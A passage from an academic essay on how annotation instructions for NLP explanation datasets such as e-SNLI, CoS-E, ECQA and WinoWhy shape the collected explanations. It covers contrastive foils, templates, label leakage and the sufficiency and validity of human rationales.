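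Asked "Why is this not an attack?" about most harmless comments, an annotator can likewise only point to a general absence, such as "it doesn't insult anyone", which does little more than restate the label. The question has a more informative answer when a comment is close to an attack. If someone writes "only an idiot would trust this source, and I did", the explanation is that the writer is insulting themselves. The annotator can highlight "and I did", so even the strict form of the feature claim holds here.

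In a neutral NLI pair, the premise neither establishes the hypothesis nor rules it out. In an example from Wiegreffe and Marasović, the premise describes a shirtless man in white shorts, and the hypothesis has a man in white shorts running on the sidewalk. The e-SNLI annotators were told to highlight only words in the hypothesis of a neutral pair, here "man" and "running on the sidewalk". Those words alone don't support "neutral", because they would fit "entailment" just as well if the premise described a man jogging down a sidewalk. The highlights were only a step towards written explanations, which Wiegreffe and Marasović hold are the only ones that truly justify the label.

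A good written explanation of "neutral" resembles Salmon's account of the airliner. The man could be running on the sidewalk or lying on a beach. Each scene shows that something is possible, and the sentence pair is neutral because both things are possible. Together, the two answers to "how could that be?" also answer "why neutral?". Neither scene is in the text, but a reader has to check both against it.

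Mixed film reviews pose a different problem for the strict form. Tan observes that a review can contain both praise and criticism, so its label often depends on which outweighs the other. Annotators usually mark only the words that support the label. If they highlight only the praise in a positive review, they leave out the comparison that made it positive, even though everything relevant was in the text.

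### Reasons from outside the input

Many explanations of correct labels rely on facts that the input does not contain. In Paranjape and colleagues' snack problem, the explanation needs the fact that raisins are sweeter than peanuts, which is not in the text. Wiegreffe and Marasović also describe WorldTree, a dataset of elementary-school science questions in which each answer is explained by a chain of general facts, 6.3 on average. The facts are linked by words they share with the question, the answer or one another.

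Hempel and Oppenheim's model of explanation makes sense of such cases. As Faye describes it, an explanation is an argument whose premises include a law and a statement of the particular conditions, and whose conclusion is the fact in question. The race-dog pair fits this pattern loosely:

1. General fact: race tracks are not usually in people's yards.
2. Particular conditions: the premise puts the dog on the track, and the hypothesis puts him in his yard.
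3. Conclusion: the hypothesis contradicts the premise.

The crowd worker's sentence supplies the first line, the general fact, and a highlight of "track" and "yard" supplies the second, the particulars. On this model, a reader of either has to fill in the other half of the explanation. An explanation still has to answer the why-question, but citing the input is only part of the answer. A highlight is enough when the general fact is obvious, but in a pair of short sentences the particulars are obvious, so the general fact is more useful to write down.

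Explanations of a model's output can move further from the input, because the output also depends on what the model learned. One way to measure the influence of a training example z on a score s is to compare two versions of the model:

influence of z = s(trained on all examples) − s(trained on all examples except z)

Retraining a large model for every example would take too much computation, so practical methods estimate the difference. Suppose a classifier labels the race-dog pair a contradiction, but would have labelled it neutral if its training data had lacked 200 contradictory pairs with "yard" in the hypothesis. "Because it learned from those 200 pairs" is a sound answer to "Why did the model output 'contradiction'?", since the pairs are part of the output's causal history.

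That answer is compatible with "because of the word 'yard'". A researcher tests the word by changing the text and keeping the model, and tests the training examples by changing the model and keeping the text. The 200 pairs presumably matter here because this hypothesis also mentions a yard, so the answer still depends indirectly on the input. But someone who wants to repair the classifier needs to know about the pairs, and an explanation restricted to the input would omit them. The pairs have no bearing on whether the label is correct, since the classifier would have learned the same habit if all 200 labels had been wrong.

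Researchers who study internal mechanisms often want to explain an ability rather than a single output. Ylikoski's *Causal and constitutive explanation compared* distinguishes causal explanations, which can show why an event happened, from constitutive explanations, which cite a thing's parts to explain what it can do. "How can this classifier detect contradictions?" calls for a constitutive explanation. The question isn't about any particular input, so the feature claim doesn't apply to it, and "how" is the natural word.

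Someone can still ask why the classifier gave this label to this pair and get an answer about the network's internal workings. Suppose a group of units responds whenever two sentences put the same subject in different places, and switching the group off changes the label to "neutral". "Because those units responded" is then a true answer, but it is incomplete because the units were responding to "track" and "yard". A fuller answer would explain how those words activated the units and how the units affected the label. It would supply for the model the link that Tan finds missing when an annotator gives only evidence.

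### What people are able to explain

Even if everyone agreed on what an explanation should cite, annotators might be unable to provide it. Tan draws on Keil and the philosopher Robert Wilson, who place explanation between understanding and full theories, and well above prediction. Most drivers can predict that a car will start when they turn the key, but few can explain in detail why it does. Someone who could explain it could also predict what happens after a particular part breaks. Labelling requires only the kind of prediction that most drivers can make. Similarly, almost anyone knows not to slap a stranger, but Tan doubts that many could explain this with a theory of morality.

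Tan also stresses that explanations are always incomplete, since nobody starts from axioms and writes out every step. In one e-SNLI example, the premise is that men in green hats "appear to be attending" a gay pride festival, and the hypothesis is that men are attending a festival. The annotator's explanation was that the men are attending the festival, which Tan cites as merely repeating the hypothesis. The explanation also skips the one step a reader might question, from appearing to attend to attending. An explanation can omit the laws of logic without harm, but one that omits the doubtful step is of little use to anyone who doubts the label.

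People's explanations are also limited by how well they know their own minds. Tan cites a classic 1977 paper in which the psychologists Richard Nisbett and Timothy Wilson argued that people's reports of their mental processes can be highly inaccurate. He also cites research on admission decisions, where people can use legitimate information to justify a preference that depends on race. An admissions officer might point to a candidate's grades, which could be a good reason to admit the candidate even though they had no effect on the officer's choice.

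Tan's argument counts most against treating an explanation as a record of why the annotator chose the label. It matters much less if the explanation is meant to show why the label is correct, because other people can check the stated reason against the text. Tan says that people can follow shared guidelines when judging whether one sentence entails another, but not when reporting how they reached that judgement.

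In some tasks, people cannot reliably predict the label. Tan distinguishes emulation tasks, in which a model learns to copy human judgement, from discovery tasks, in which the label comes from the world. Discovery tasks include predicting how popular a tweet will be or how a medical treatment will turn out. Wiegreffe and Marasović add that people may struggle to explain labels for deception and reoffending, even after intensive training.

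Asking why makes sense in these cases. A tweet's popularity is an event with causes, so theories of causal explanation fit it better than they fit a contradiction between two sentences. But an annotator can offer only a hypothesis about those causes, and the hypothesis may look just like an explanation from someone who knows them. Tan notes that people can produce explanations even for incorrect labels, which is a strong reason not to assume an explanation is correct just because a person wrote it.

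### The case for keeping the question

Another version of Wiegreffe and Marasović's review goes further than their wording about what dataset builders "often" ask, saying that explanations are "implicitly or explicitly designed to answer" why an input has its label. This is too broad to describe every dataset, since Tan's procedures and highlights more directly answer "how" and "which".

Asking why an input has its label is a useful way to organise the field. The review covers 65 datasets, on tasks as different as judging film reviews, answering science questions and controlling a self-driving car. The question gives them a common target, the link between an input and its label, so we can ask whether any recorded explanation supports its label. It also doesn't require the explanation to use highlights, general facts or causes, so dataset builders can choose whichever suits the task.

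Wiegreffe and Marasović think no single definition covers every explanation, so they suggest that researchers define a suitable form for each task, with help from experts or from other fields. They also warn against treating one dataset's requirements as necessary for all. For example, the e-SNLI guidelines required explanations to make sense without the original sentences, but this was a decision about that dataset rather than a condition on explanations in general.

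Salmon remarks that the form of the question matters little to philosophers who think explaining a fact means uncovering the mechanisms behind it. Annotators, however, have only the question's wording to guide what they write. Tan accepts that explanations are supposed to answer "why is [input] assigned [label]?", but considers the literal question too open-ended to produce useful replies, so researchers often ask annotators something more specific.

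## How do annotation instructions turn the why-question into data?

Tan calls the more specific questions that annotators receive "proxy questions". His examples from film reviews show how much the wording of these questions matters. In 2007, Zaidan and colleagues had annotators justify a positive review by highlighting "the most important words and phrases" that would tell someone to see the film. In 2020, Sen and colleagues asked for "ALL words that reflect this sentiment".

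A positive review might read, "Superb acting, gorgeous photography, a slightly flat ending. Take the whole family." An annotator following the first instruction might highlight only "Superb acting" and "Take the whole family". Under the second instruction, she should also highlight "gorgeous", but she might leave out the last sentence because none of its words expresses a feeling. Both sets of highlights answer "Why is this review positive?", but the first only has to be convincing, while the second is meant to be comprehensive.

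The rest of the instructions increased the difference. In 2007, Zaidan and colleagues gave annotators the verdict and told them not to go out of their way to mark everything. Annotators were told that they could skim plot summaries, and that they were probably working too hard if they reread a paragraph for more evidence. Sen and colleagues' annotators first decided for themselves whether the review was positive. Their highlights may therefore reflect what they noticed while judging, whereas those from Zaidan and colleagues support a verdict the annotators had been given.

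Some researchers dropped the word "why". For social media posts, Sap and colleagues asked which stereotype or characteristic of a group the post referred to or implied, which is a what-question. To collect explanations of what people in pictures are doing, Park and colleagues had annotators complete the sentence "I can tell the person is doing (action) because". Annotators asked "Why is this person juggling?" might guess at a motive, such as a wish to amuse children, but to complete Park and colleagues' sentence they have to give evidence, such as three balls in the air. This wording makes it hard for annotators to explain the event by mistake instead of the label.

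Wadden and colleagues collected sentences from scientific abstracts that support or refute a claim. Annotators had to check whether they could reasonably reach the verdict from the selected sentences alone, and remove any sentence they didn't need. The remaining sentences are close to what Ignatiev and colleagues define as a "why" explanation, which is a minimal set that guarantees the output. However, in this dataset a reader has to reach the conclusion instead of a classifier.

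All requests for highlights or excerpts build in the assumption that features of the input explain the label, because annotators can only answer by citing the input. Kutlu and colleagues allowed an exception when they asked people to judge the relevance of web pages. The judges had to paste in two or three sentences that supported their decision, but they could also reply that the text had not helped them decide.

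### Two steps in e-SNLI

In e-SNLI, the main question is almost the literal one: "Why is a pair of sentences in a relation of entailment, neutrality, or contradiction?" Camburu and colleagues narrowed it through rules instead. For the race-dog pair, the annotator saw the premise, the hypothesis and the label "contradiction", and then worked in two steps:

1. She highlighted the words she considered essential for the label, such as "track" and "yard". For a contradiction, she had to choose at least one word from each sentence.
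2. She wrote an explanation using those words. At least half of them had to keep their exact spelling. Camburu and colleagues did not insist on all of them because that might have produced ungrammatical sentences.

A check in the browser blocked explanations that had fewer than three words or copied one of the sentences. The researchers believed a correct explanation has to state a link between the key words, so they also checked that each explanation used some words the annotator had not highlighted. "A race track is not usually in someone's yard" meets all these conditions. It reuses "track" and "yard" and links them with "not usually in".

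The first step imposes the strict form of the feature claim, since the annotator must pick out parts of the input before she can write anything. The second step limits what she can write. If she highlighted only "track" and "yard", the explanation "A dog can't be in two places at once" would break the rule because it reuses neither word, even though it is arguably a better reason for the label than the one about race tracks.

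But explanations also had to be self-contained, meaning that they had to make sense to someone who hadn't read the two sentences. Camburu and colleagues preferred "Anyone can knit, not just women," a general fact about knitting, to "It cannot be inferred they are women," which makes sense only next to the original pair. Annotators therefore had to use words from the input to state something that is true outside it.

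Camburu and colleagues also encouraged annotators to focus on the less obvious elements rather than on parts of the premise that the hypothesis repeats word for word. This instruction probably prevented many empty explanations. In the race-dog pair, however, it steered annotators away from the repeated words "A white race dog", and so from the doubt about whether both sentences describe the same dog.

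The procedure didn't require annotators to agree with the label. When the same person can't provide both the label and the explanation, Wiegreffe and Marasović suggest adding a question to check for agreement.

### A hidden foil for each label

Camburu and colleagues asked annotators for different things depending on the label. Dividing the hypothesis into parts shows why. "A white race dog runs around his yard" has at least three: there is a white race dog, it is running, and it is in his yard. The table is slightly simplified, because a premise can also rule out a combination of parts that are each possible alone.

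| Label | What makes the label correct | What the annotator had to explain |
|---|---|---|
| Entailment | The premise establishes every part. | Every part that is not already in the premise |
| Contradiction | The premise rules out at least one part. | At least one element |
| Neutral | The premise leaves at least one part open and does not rule out the hypothesis. | At least one element |

The rule for entailment makes "neutral" the foil. If the annotator leaves a part of the hypothesis unexplained, the premise may not establish that part, and the pair could still be neutral. By explaining every required part, she answers the question "Why entailment rather than neutral?" even though no one asked her.

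For a neutral pair, the foil is "entailment". In one example, a child laughs in a swing while a dark-haired woman stands behind her, and the hypothesis is that a young mother is playing with her daughter. The explanation is "Child does not imply daughter and woman does not imply mother." This explains why the label isn't "entailment" but not why it isn't "contradiction", because a premise also doesn't imply a hypothesis that contradicts it. In another e-SNLI pair, an adult holds a stick and the hypothesis describes the adult as empty-handed. Holding a stick does not imply being empty-handed, but the correct label is "contradiction". To rule out that label for the swing pair, the annotator would have to add that the woman could be the child's mother, which the rules did not require.

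For neutral pairs, annotators could highlight words only in the hypothesis, which strengthened the same foil. Camburu and colleagues set this rule to emphasise that the relation runs in one direction and to keep annotators from confusing the two sentences. But highlighting "mother" and "daughter" also draws attention to what the premise doesn't establish.

The rule for contradictions does not specify which other label is the foil. One real conflict between the sentences is enough, since it excludes both. However, the rule did not require the conflict to be strict, so a sentence containing "not usually" could pass. Camburu and colleagues believe that these label-specific rules put annotators "into the correct mindset". That seems likely, but they do not present it as a measured effect.

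### Fewer rules, or no wrong answers to argue against

Rajani, McCann and colleagues (2019), in *Explain Yourself! Leveraging Language Models for Commonsense Reasoning*, used a looser procedure for CoS-E, a set of explanations for multiple-choice questions about everyday life. In one question, about what people are trying to do when they eat a hamburger with friends, the options are "have fun", "tasty" and "indigestion". Annotators saw the options and the correct answer, followed by the prompt "Why is the predicted output the most appropriate answer?"

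This wording mixes two readings of "why". "Predicted output" sounds like something a model produced, but the annotators were explaining the correct answer. "Most appropriate" also implies a comparison with the other options, although the question contains no "rather than".

Annotators had to highlight at least one word of the question and write an explanation of at least four words based on the highlight. They couldn't just copy from the question or the options. They didn't have to reuse a share of the highlighted words or write self-contained sentences. There were also no rules for particular labels, which would have been hard to write because the options change with every question.

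Some annotators explained the answer by eliminating the wrong options. Rajani and colleagues take this as a sign that the questions were difficult even for people. Another possible explanation is the prompt, since anyone who has to defend "the most appropriate" of several visible options has a reason to mention the others.

Crowd workers on VCR, a dataset of questions about film stills, followed a different order. *From Recognition to Cognition* (2018) describes how they saw a picture with software-tagged people and objects, and captions from the film clip. Each worker wrote one to three questions about the picture, answered them, and explained each answer in free text. References to the tagged people and objects linked the annotations to the picture, and each worker had to include at least one on average. Because the workers chose the answers themselves, their explanations are "ecologically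 valid" in Jiang and colleagues' sense.

The workers had no wrong answers to argue against, because none existed yet. An algorithm added them afterwards by reusing correct answers to other questions. For question qᵢ with the correct answer rᵢ, it gives an answer rⱼ from elsewhere the weight

Wᵢⱼ = log P_rel(qᵢ, rⱼ) + λ log(1 − P_sim(rᵢ, rⱼ))

Here P_rel is a language model's estimate of how relevant rⱼ is to the question, and P_sim is another model's estimate of how similar rⱼ is to the correct answer. A good wrong answer fits the question but differs in meaning from the correct one, and λ balances these two aims. The algorithm matches questions and answers to maximize the total weight. Each correct answer also serves as a wrong answer to three other questions, so every question has four options. The algorithm matches explanations the same way, and a model has to pick the correct one out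 of four.

A worker may have had an alternative in mind while writing her explanation, but she couldn't have known which options a model would later have to reject, so if the explanation counts against those options, it does so by coincidence.

About 38% of the VCR questions are "why" or "how" questions about the scene, so a worker often had to explain both something in the scene and why the answer was right. For the question of why person 4 is pointing at person 1, the answer gives a reason for the pointing, and the explanation has to justify that answer. It might mention that person 4 is looking at the server, which supports the answer but didn't cause the pointing.

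In Ho, Sharma and colleagues (2022), in *WIKIWHY*, by contrast, both whys concern the world and there is no label to justify. One question is why precipitation is falling in the Tigris and Euphrates river basin, and the answer is climate change. Workers then explained how the cause leads to the effect, entering one idea at a time in separate fields. If C is the cause, E the effect and S₁ to S_k the sentences of the explanation, the aim is

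C ∧ S₁ ∧ ... ∧ S_k ⊢ E

so that the cause and the sentences together imply the effect. Only 36% of the explanations have two or more steps, even though the form invited them.

### Arguing against every wrong option

ECQA covers the same questions as the later version of CoS-E, so they are easy to compare. One question is what you are waiting alongside in a reception area, and the options are "people", "motel", "hotels", "chair" and "hospital". The CoS-E annotator wrote, "People waiting alongside with when you're in a reception area", which only restates the question with the answer filled in. The ECQA explanation adds that you can't wait along with a motel, a hotel, a chair or a hospital.

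*Investigating the Benefits of Free-Form Rationales* (Sun, Swayamdipta and colleagues, 2022) calls ECQA explanations contrastive because they give reasons for choosing the correct option and for rejecting the other four. Aggarwal and colleagues, who built ECQA, compared it with CoS-E partly on "refutation completeness", so arguing against those four foils was part of the standard for a good explanation.

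Sun and colleagues asked raters to compare the ECQA and CoS-E explanations for 120 questions. The raters found that only the ECQA explanation supplied useful background knowledge in 65% of cases, only the CoS-E explanation in 9%, and both in 21%. The foils don't account for the whole difference, since Aggarwal and colleagues also used a more careful procedure overall to build ECQA.

Refuting every wrong option can lead to false claims when some of those options are also reasonable. For another question, about where adults use glue sticks, the correct answer is "office". The ECQA explanation rules out classrooms and schools because "Adults don't go to classroom and school", which is false because teachers do. The annotator could accurately write that offices are a more typical place, but that would compare two acceptable answers rather than refute one.

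The problem disappears when the only two options are opposites. Sun and colleagues mention QuaRTz, a dataset that includes a question about whether a box of feathers would be lighter or heavier than a box of bricks. Any good argument for "lighter" is also an argument against "heavier", so requiring annotators to address the foil separately would add little.

### "Rather than the other" in WinoWhy

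In *WinoWhy* (Zhang, Zhao and Song, 2020), annotators had to write why a pronoun refers to one candidate "rather than the other", so the why-question explicitly includes the foil. The dataset contains their reasons for the answers to 273 questions about pronouns. These questions come in pairs that differ by about one word and have opposite answers. In "The fish ate the worm. It was hungry", "it" is the fish, but if "hungry" becomes "tasty", "it" is the worm.

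The annotators also saw two other versions of the question. In the detailed instructions, which Tan reprints, they had to write "how you would decide" that the selected candidate is more likely. The sentence they had to complete began in the form "It refers to fish because". One task thus combined a contrastive why-question, a how-question and a plain "because". The annotators received the answer in advance, although Zhang and colleagues describe the results as people's reasons for their own choices.

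Five annotators answered each question, giving 1,365 reasons. Another five people judged each reason, and Zhang and colleagues kept the 992 that at least four of them found plausible.

Annotators did not always mention the foil, even when it was named. One reason given for choosing the fish over the worm, "Hungry staff [presumably 'stuff'] tend to eat", doesn't mention the worm. It still favours the fish, because hunger is a reason to eat, not to be eaten.

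Other reasons did not favour either candidate. One pair of questions is about a trophy that doesn't fit into a suitcase because "it" is too small or too large. The reason "Only small objects can fit into large objects" was plausible for both versions, even though they have opposite answers. It is a general fact about the two candidates, so the reader still needs the word "small" or "large" to work out which one the pronoun refers to. An annotator can compare the correct answer with the foil and still not explain what decides between them.

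The table compares the five procedures. The questions for VCR and ECQA are paraphrases.

| Dataset | Question | Shown to annotators | Required link to the input | Implied foil |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| e-SNLI | Why is the pair in this relation? | Both sentences and the label | Highlight words and reuse half of them | "Neutral" for entailment, "entailment" for neutral, open for contradiction |
| CoS-E | Why is this "the most appropriate answer"? | Question, options and correct answer | Highlight at least one word of the question | The other options, but nobody has to mention them |
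| VCR | Why is your answer right? | Film still and captions | Refer to tagged people or objects | None |
| ECQA | Why is this option right and each of the others wrong? | Question, options and correct answer | Address the options | Every other option |
| WinoWhy | Why this candidate "rather than the other"? | Sentence, both candidates and the answer | No highlighting | The other candidate |

### Was there no contrastive dataset in 2021?

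ECQA and WinoWhy, which are both in Wiegreffe and Marasović's own list of free-text datasets, count against their statement that, to the best of their knowledge, no dataset contained contrastive free-text or structured explanations. They might have meant that the explanation itself has to mention an alternative, in which case some WinoWhy reasons don't qualify, but ECQA explanations do. If it is enough for the question to name the foil, WinoWhy qualifies. It is hard to find a reading of "contrastive" that excludes both datasets. Still, they were right that contrast was rare, as most datasets in their review have nothing comparable.

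Their two proposals for adding contrast would produce quite different data. A "why...instead of..." question yields arguments for the correct label and against a foil. WinoWhy already used this kind of question, and ECQA contains much the same kind of arguments.

The other proposal is to explain labels besides the gold one as an additional training signal. An annotator might then have to argue for "neutral" on the race-dog pair. She might answer that the dog could have been on the track on Saturday and in his yard on Sunday. This explains how a sensible person could choose another label more than it argues against "contradiction". Jiang and colleagues' NLI dataset contains explanations of this kind, because annotators who disagreed about a pair each explained their own label.

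Wiegreffe and Marasović also recommend collecting negative explanations, which are bad explanations of the correct label. WinoWhy shows one way to get them with little effort. For each question, Zhang and colleagues combined five reasons written by people for that question, five written by people for its twin with the opposite answer, and five generated by GPT-2. After another round of judging, they had 1,270 good reasons and 1,595 bad ones. A reason for the twin question makes a tempting wrong answer because it is fluent, relevant and often true. People still have to check such reasons because some, as in the trophy example, are good for both questions.

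### Doctors on the wrong answers

Some of the fullest contrastive explanations come from medical exam questions. *You Can Do Better! If You Elaborate the Reason When Making Prediction* (Li, Tao and colleagues, 2021) contains medical experts' explanations of the answers to about 2,650 five-option Chinese exam questions. The experts' task was to analyse why the correct option was correct. Their explanations also cover why the other options are wrong, which Li and colleagues call the "contrastive part".

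So a plain question produced contrastive answers here, as it sometimes did in CoS-E. This was more likely because the experts could see all the options, and because the researchers checked that a reader could work out the correct answer from the question, the options and the explanation. Ruling out the wrong options is an obvious way to pass that check.

*MedExpQA* (Alonso, Oronoz and Agerri, 2024) uses commentaries that were not written for a dataset. Every year, volunteer doctors from the Spanish project CasiMedicos comment on the exam that decides who gets a hospital training post, giving reasons for the correct option and against the incorrect ones. Annotators later marked which passages belonged to which options, and there are parallel versions in English, French and Italian.

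Alonso and colleagues used the commentaries to see how much they help a model answer the questions, and gave them to the models in three forms:

- the whole commentary
- only the passages about the incorrect options
- the whole commentary, with explicit references to the options hidden

The second form isolates the contrast by giving the model only arguments against the wrong options, so the model has to find the right one by elimination. Few other datasets allow this test, because their explanations usually put the reasons for one option and against the others in the same sentence or only imply them.

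The doctors, who answered no proxy question, were presumably writing for people preparing for the exam, many of whom will have picked a wrong option and want to know what was wrong with it. A doctor who knows these readers can guess which options tempted them. The e-SNLI annotators did not know who would read their sentences, so the rules had to supply the foil.

Unprompted commentary is harder to separate into parts afterwards. *Explanatory Argument Extraction of Correct Answers in Resident Medical Exams* (2023) compares CasiMedicos with another set of commentaries, MIR Asturias, for training models to find the passage that explains the correct answer. The passages in CasiMedicos were harder to find, probably because the MIR Asturias commentaries follow a clear pattern, with each passage linked to its option. The researchers had suspected that the CasiMedicos passages were longer, but they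 turned out to be shorter. A dataset builder who wants to study the contrast separately would therefore do better to collect it in its own field.

*XplainLLM* (2023) has separate fields for why a model chose its answer and why it did not choose the others. These explanations are about the model's predictions, which the dataset marks as correct or incorrect. Some of the "why" explanations are for wrong answers, so they can't be used as reasons why a label is right. Medical BIOS, the set of biographies that Eberle and colleagues released, also names the foil, but its explanations are only highlights.

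### Documenting the question

These comparisons are possible only if researchers publish what they asked annotators. Tan could not work out the exact question in eight of the 18 papers on free-text explanations of how a text leads to its label, or in three of the five on step-by-step procedures. Some of the eight used explanations that were scraped or generated automatically, so there may have been no question to report.

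Wiegreffe and Marasović recommend publishing the instructions word for word, or giving access to the annotation interface or a screenshot of it. They point out that authors often summarize the instructions by reporting only that annotators highlighted words "supporting" or "indicating" the label, and that other researchers have drawn opposite conclusions from such summaries about whether the same highlights were comprehensive.

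They also recommend a datasheet that lists every constraint on the explanations, whether a valid explanation must meet it, and how it might affect models trained on the data. An e-SNLI datasheet, for example, could list self-contained wording as a design choice rather than a requirement for validity.

The same distinction applies to the other e-SNLI rules. Annotators must explain every new part of an entailed hypothesis for the justification to be complete, because if any part is left unexplained, the pair could still be neutral. The requirements to highlight words first, reuse half of them and write at least three words are conveniences that help catch careless work. The rule for neutral pairs is harder to classify, since an annotator could follow it and address only one of the two foils.

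Wiegreffe and Marasović advise running a pilot study before setting any annotation rules, to see how people explain the task without them. Paranjape and colleagues did this and found that most annotators contrasted the two answers. For a task like theirs, a question that names the foil would ask people to do what they already tend to do. If few people in a pilot draw contrasts, the dataset builder has to decide whether the explanations need them.

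A datasheet should also record which alternatives the annotators could see. Explanations from CoS-E and VCR may look much the same in a training set, but only the CoS-E annotators could see the wrong answers while writing.

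## What marks does the framing leave on the collected explanations?

The e-SNLI rules required the most from annotators when the label was "entailment", and annotators also made mistakes most often on those pairs. Camburu and colleagues graded 1,000 explanations by hand and gave partial credit when an annotator supplied only some of the required arguments. The error rate was 19.55% for entailment, 9.38% for contradiction and 7.26% for neutral pairs, with an overall rate of 9.62%.

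They give two reasons for the difference. Annotators had an incentive to write little, so they often mentioned only one argument where the label needed several. In many entailed pairs, the hypothesis is almost a subset of the premise, and annotators just repeated it. The second problem comes from the question as much as from the annotators. If the premise is that a man in a red coat is walking his dog, and the hypothesis is that a man is walking his dog, almost the only answer to "Why entailment?" is that the premise says so.

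### Are templates a defect?

Some annotators satisfied the rules by inserting the whole premise and hypothesis into a template, such as "Just because [entire premise] doesn't mean [entire hypothesis]". Camburu and colleagues listed such templates, found that 11% of the explanations nearly matched one, and had annotators rewrite them.

Even so, most e-SNLI explanations follow one of 28 templates, each belonging to one label. Camburu, Shillingford and colleagues (2019) identified these templates by hand in *Make Up Your Mind! Adversarial Generation of Inconsistent Natural Language Explanations*.

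| Label | Templates | Examples |
|---|---|---|
| Entailment | 13 | X is a type of Y; X implies Y; X must be Y |
| Neutral | 6 | Not all X are Y; X is not necessarily Y; X does not imply Y |
| Contradiction | 9 | X is the opposite of Y; X and Y are different; one cannot be X and Y at the same time |

Wiegreffe and Marasović ask how these templates differ from the discarded ones, and whether all template-like explanations are uninformative. The templates differ mainly in what fills the gaps. The discarded ones mostly take whole sentences, so they only restate the label. In the remaining ones, X and Y are the key elements of the pair. For example, "A dog is a type of animal" identifies the two words that matter and how they are related.

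The 2019 paper calls the templates "a natural consequence of the task", which is plausible because NLI labels name relations between sentences. Similarly, good answers to "Why isn't 91 a prime number?" and "Why isn't 51 a prime number?" both give two factors. Wiegreffe and Marasović recommend building such a structure into the annotation form if it appears in a pilot study.

An explanation with a natural form can still give a poor reason. "X and Y are different" is a weak argument for a contradiction, since a jacket and a hat are different but one person can wear both. A model trained on e-SNLI was given a premise about a biker in a forest and a hypothesis about a man on a motorcycle on a highway. It explained the contradiction with "Biker and man are different", although a biker can be a man.

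The neutral templates also keep the foil that was implicit in the annotation rules, since all six contain the same reason against entailment, that X does not guarantee Y. "Not all X are Y" also suggests that some X are Y, which counts slightly against contradiction.

### Guessing the label from the explanation

Because the templates differ by label, an explanation's wording often reveals its label, which is called label leakage. Camburu and colleagues trained a classifier that was given only the explanation, and it predicted the correct label 96.83% of the time. A similar network given the premise and hypothesis but no explanation was right about 84% of the time. The comparison unfairly favors the first classifier because the annotators knew the label when they wrote the explanations.

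Leakage is not necessarily a fault, since an explanation of a contradiction should make it clear that the sentences conflict. Sun and colleagues note that leakage doesn't make an explanation less useful to people, but that it matters when the explanation is used as training data, because a model can learn to infer the label from the wording. Leakage also complicates scoring.

Camburu and colleagues also give an example of an explanation that doesn't reveal its label. "A woman is a person" explains both why "A woman is in the park" entails "A person is in the park" and why the same premise contradicts "There is no person in the park".

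For both pairs, the explanation answers "Why not neutral?", because once we know that a woman is a person, the premise settles whether there is a person in the park. It doesn't answer "Why entailment rather than contradiction?", which depends on the word "no" in the hypothesis. The explanation is enough for readers who can see both sentences, since they will notice that word, but readers who see only the explanation can't tell which label it supports.

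An annotator could fix this for the second pair by writing that there can't be no person in the park if a woman is there. That explanation makes sense on its own and rules out entailment, but it also gives the label away. The more completely an explanation rules out the other labels without relying on the input, the easier it is to guess the label from it.

The same trade-off appears in the multiple-choice datasets. Sun and colleagues showed people the answer options and an explanation, but not the question, and asked them to guess the correct answer. People succeeded for 43% of the CoS-E explanations and 78% of the ECQA explanations. ECQA explanations reject each of the four wrong options by name, which leaves only the correct one. They also always begin with the correct option, so a model could learn to choose whichever option the explanation mentions first. Sun and colleagues suggest shuffling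 the sentences to prevent this.

### Copied and irrelevant answers in CoS-E

CoS-E explanations leak the answer less than ECQA explanations do, partly because many are irrelevant. Sun and colleagues sorted all 1,221 explanations in the CoS-E development set by whether they leaked the answer and whether they added background knowledge.

| | Gives away the answer | Does not |
|---|---|---|
| Adds background knowledge | 6.72% | 4.83% |
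| Adds none | 44.80% | 43.65% |

In total, 88.45% of the explanations added no background knowledge. The explanation was "discount shop retail shop" for a question about where to find a cheap book, and "This word is most relevant" for one about why a person would like a large house. The second is useless as an explanation, but it is close to a literal reply to the CoS-E prompt, a question about why the answer was "the most appropriate".

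Sun and colleagues also wrote empty explanations by turning the question into a statement with the answer filled in. They then asked people which explanation, if either, they would give to someone who lacked the background knowledge to understand the answer. For CoS-E, people chose the original explanation in 3% of cases, the empty one in 5% and neither in 92%. For ECQA, where the empty explanation also listed the wrong options, people chose the original in 73% of cases and the empty one in 9%.

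A few annotators may have caused some of the damage. The sentence "rivers flow trough valleys", misspelling included, is the explanation for 529 different CoS-E questions, and Wiegreffe and Marasović think a single annotator was probably responsible. The work on e-SNLI was also unevenly divided. Its 6,325 workers wrote an average of 86 explanations each, with a standard deviation of 403, so some must have written many hundreds.

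### Highlights that are not enough

Highlights have a different weakness, which Carton, Rathore and Tan (2020), in *Evaluating and Characterizing Human Rationales*, measured by giving models only the words that people had highlighted. Their measure of sufficiency compares the probability p of the model's original label with and without the rest of the text:

sufficiency = 1 − max(0, p(label | whole text) − p(label | highlight only))

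A score of 1 means that the model is at least as confident when it sees only the highlight as when it sees the full input. Across six datasets, people's highlights often scored well below 1. In five of the six, they were less sufficient for RoBERTa, the most accurate model tested, than for simpler methods such as logistic regression.

A low score can come from a bad highlight or a bad model. For the claim that the album *No Way Out* was released in 1997, the highlight omitted the album's title and scored 0.005. An e-SNLI highlight scored 0.002 even though the annotator had marked "sits" in the premise and "laying" in the hypothesis. Most people would see the contradiction from those two words alone, so the low score was due to the model.

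A high score can also mislead. In the dataset of personal attacks, an annotator highlighted nothing in one harmless comment, and the empty highlight scored 0.971 because the model predicted "no attack" even for an empty text. Once Carton and colleagues adjusted for this, highlights for the "no attack" label were barely more informative than no text.

The e-SNLI rules also affected how much people highlighted. On average, annotators marked close to 40% of the words in entailed pairs but 16% in neutral pairs, where they could mark only the hypothesis. Wiegreffe and Marasović consider neutral pairs and harmless comments the most worrying cases in Carton and colleagues' results. Both labels depend on something being absent.

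### Do the explanations prove their labels?

Written explanations can supply the missing link between input and label, but the link may not hold. Valentino, Pratt-Hartman and Freitas (2021), in *Do Natural Language Explanations Represent Valid Logical Arguments?*, checked 100 examples each from e-SNLI, WorldTree and QASC, a set of science questions whose explanations consist of two facts. They call the method Explanation Entailment Verification:

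1. Write the example as an argument. For an entailed NLI pair, the premise and the explanation together are the argument's premises, and the hypothesis is its conclusion.
2. Translate the argument into formal logic.
3. Decide whether the conclusion follows, and if not, what went wrong.

The e-SNLI sample contained only entailed pairs.

| Result | e-SNLI | WorldTree | QASC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Valid, all premises needed | 31.4% | 12.2% | 17.7% |
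| Valid, some premises redundant | 31.4% | 26.5% | 7.8% |
| Invalid, a plausible premise is missing | 17.7% | 38.8% | 21.6% |
| Invalid, logical error | 9.8% | 6.1% | 17.7% |
| Invalid, no discernible argument | 9.8% | 16.3% | 35.3% |
| **All invalid** | 37.3% | 61.2% | 74.5% |

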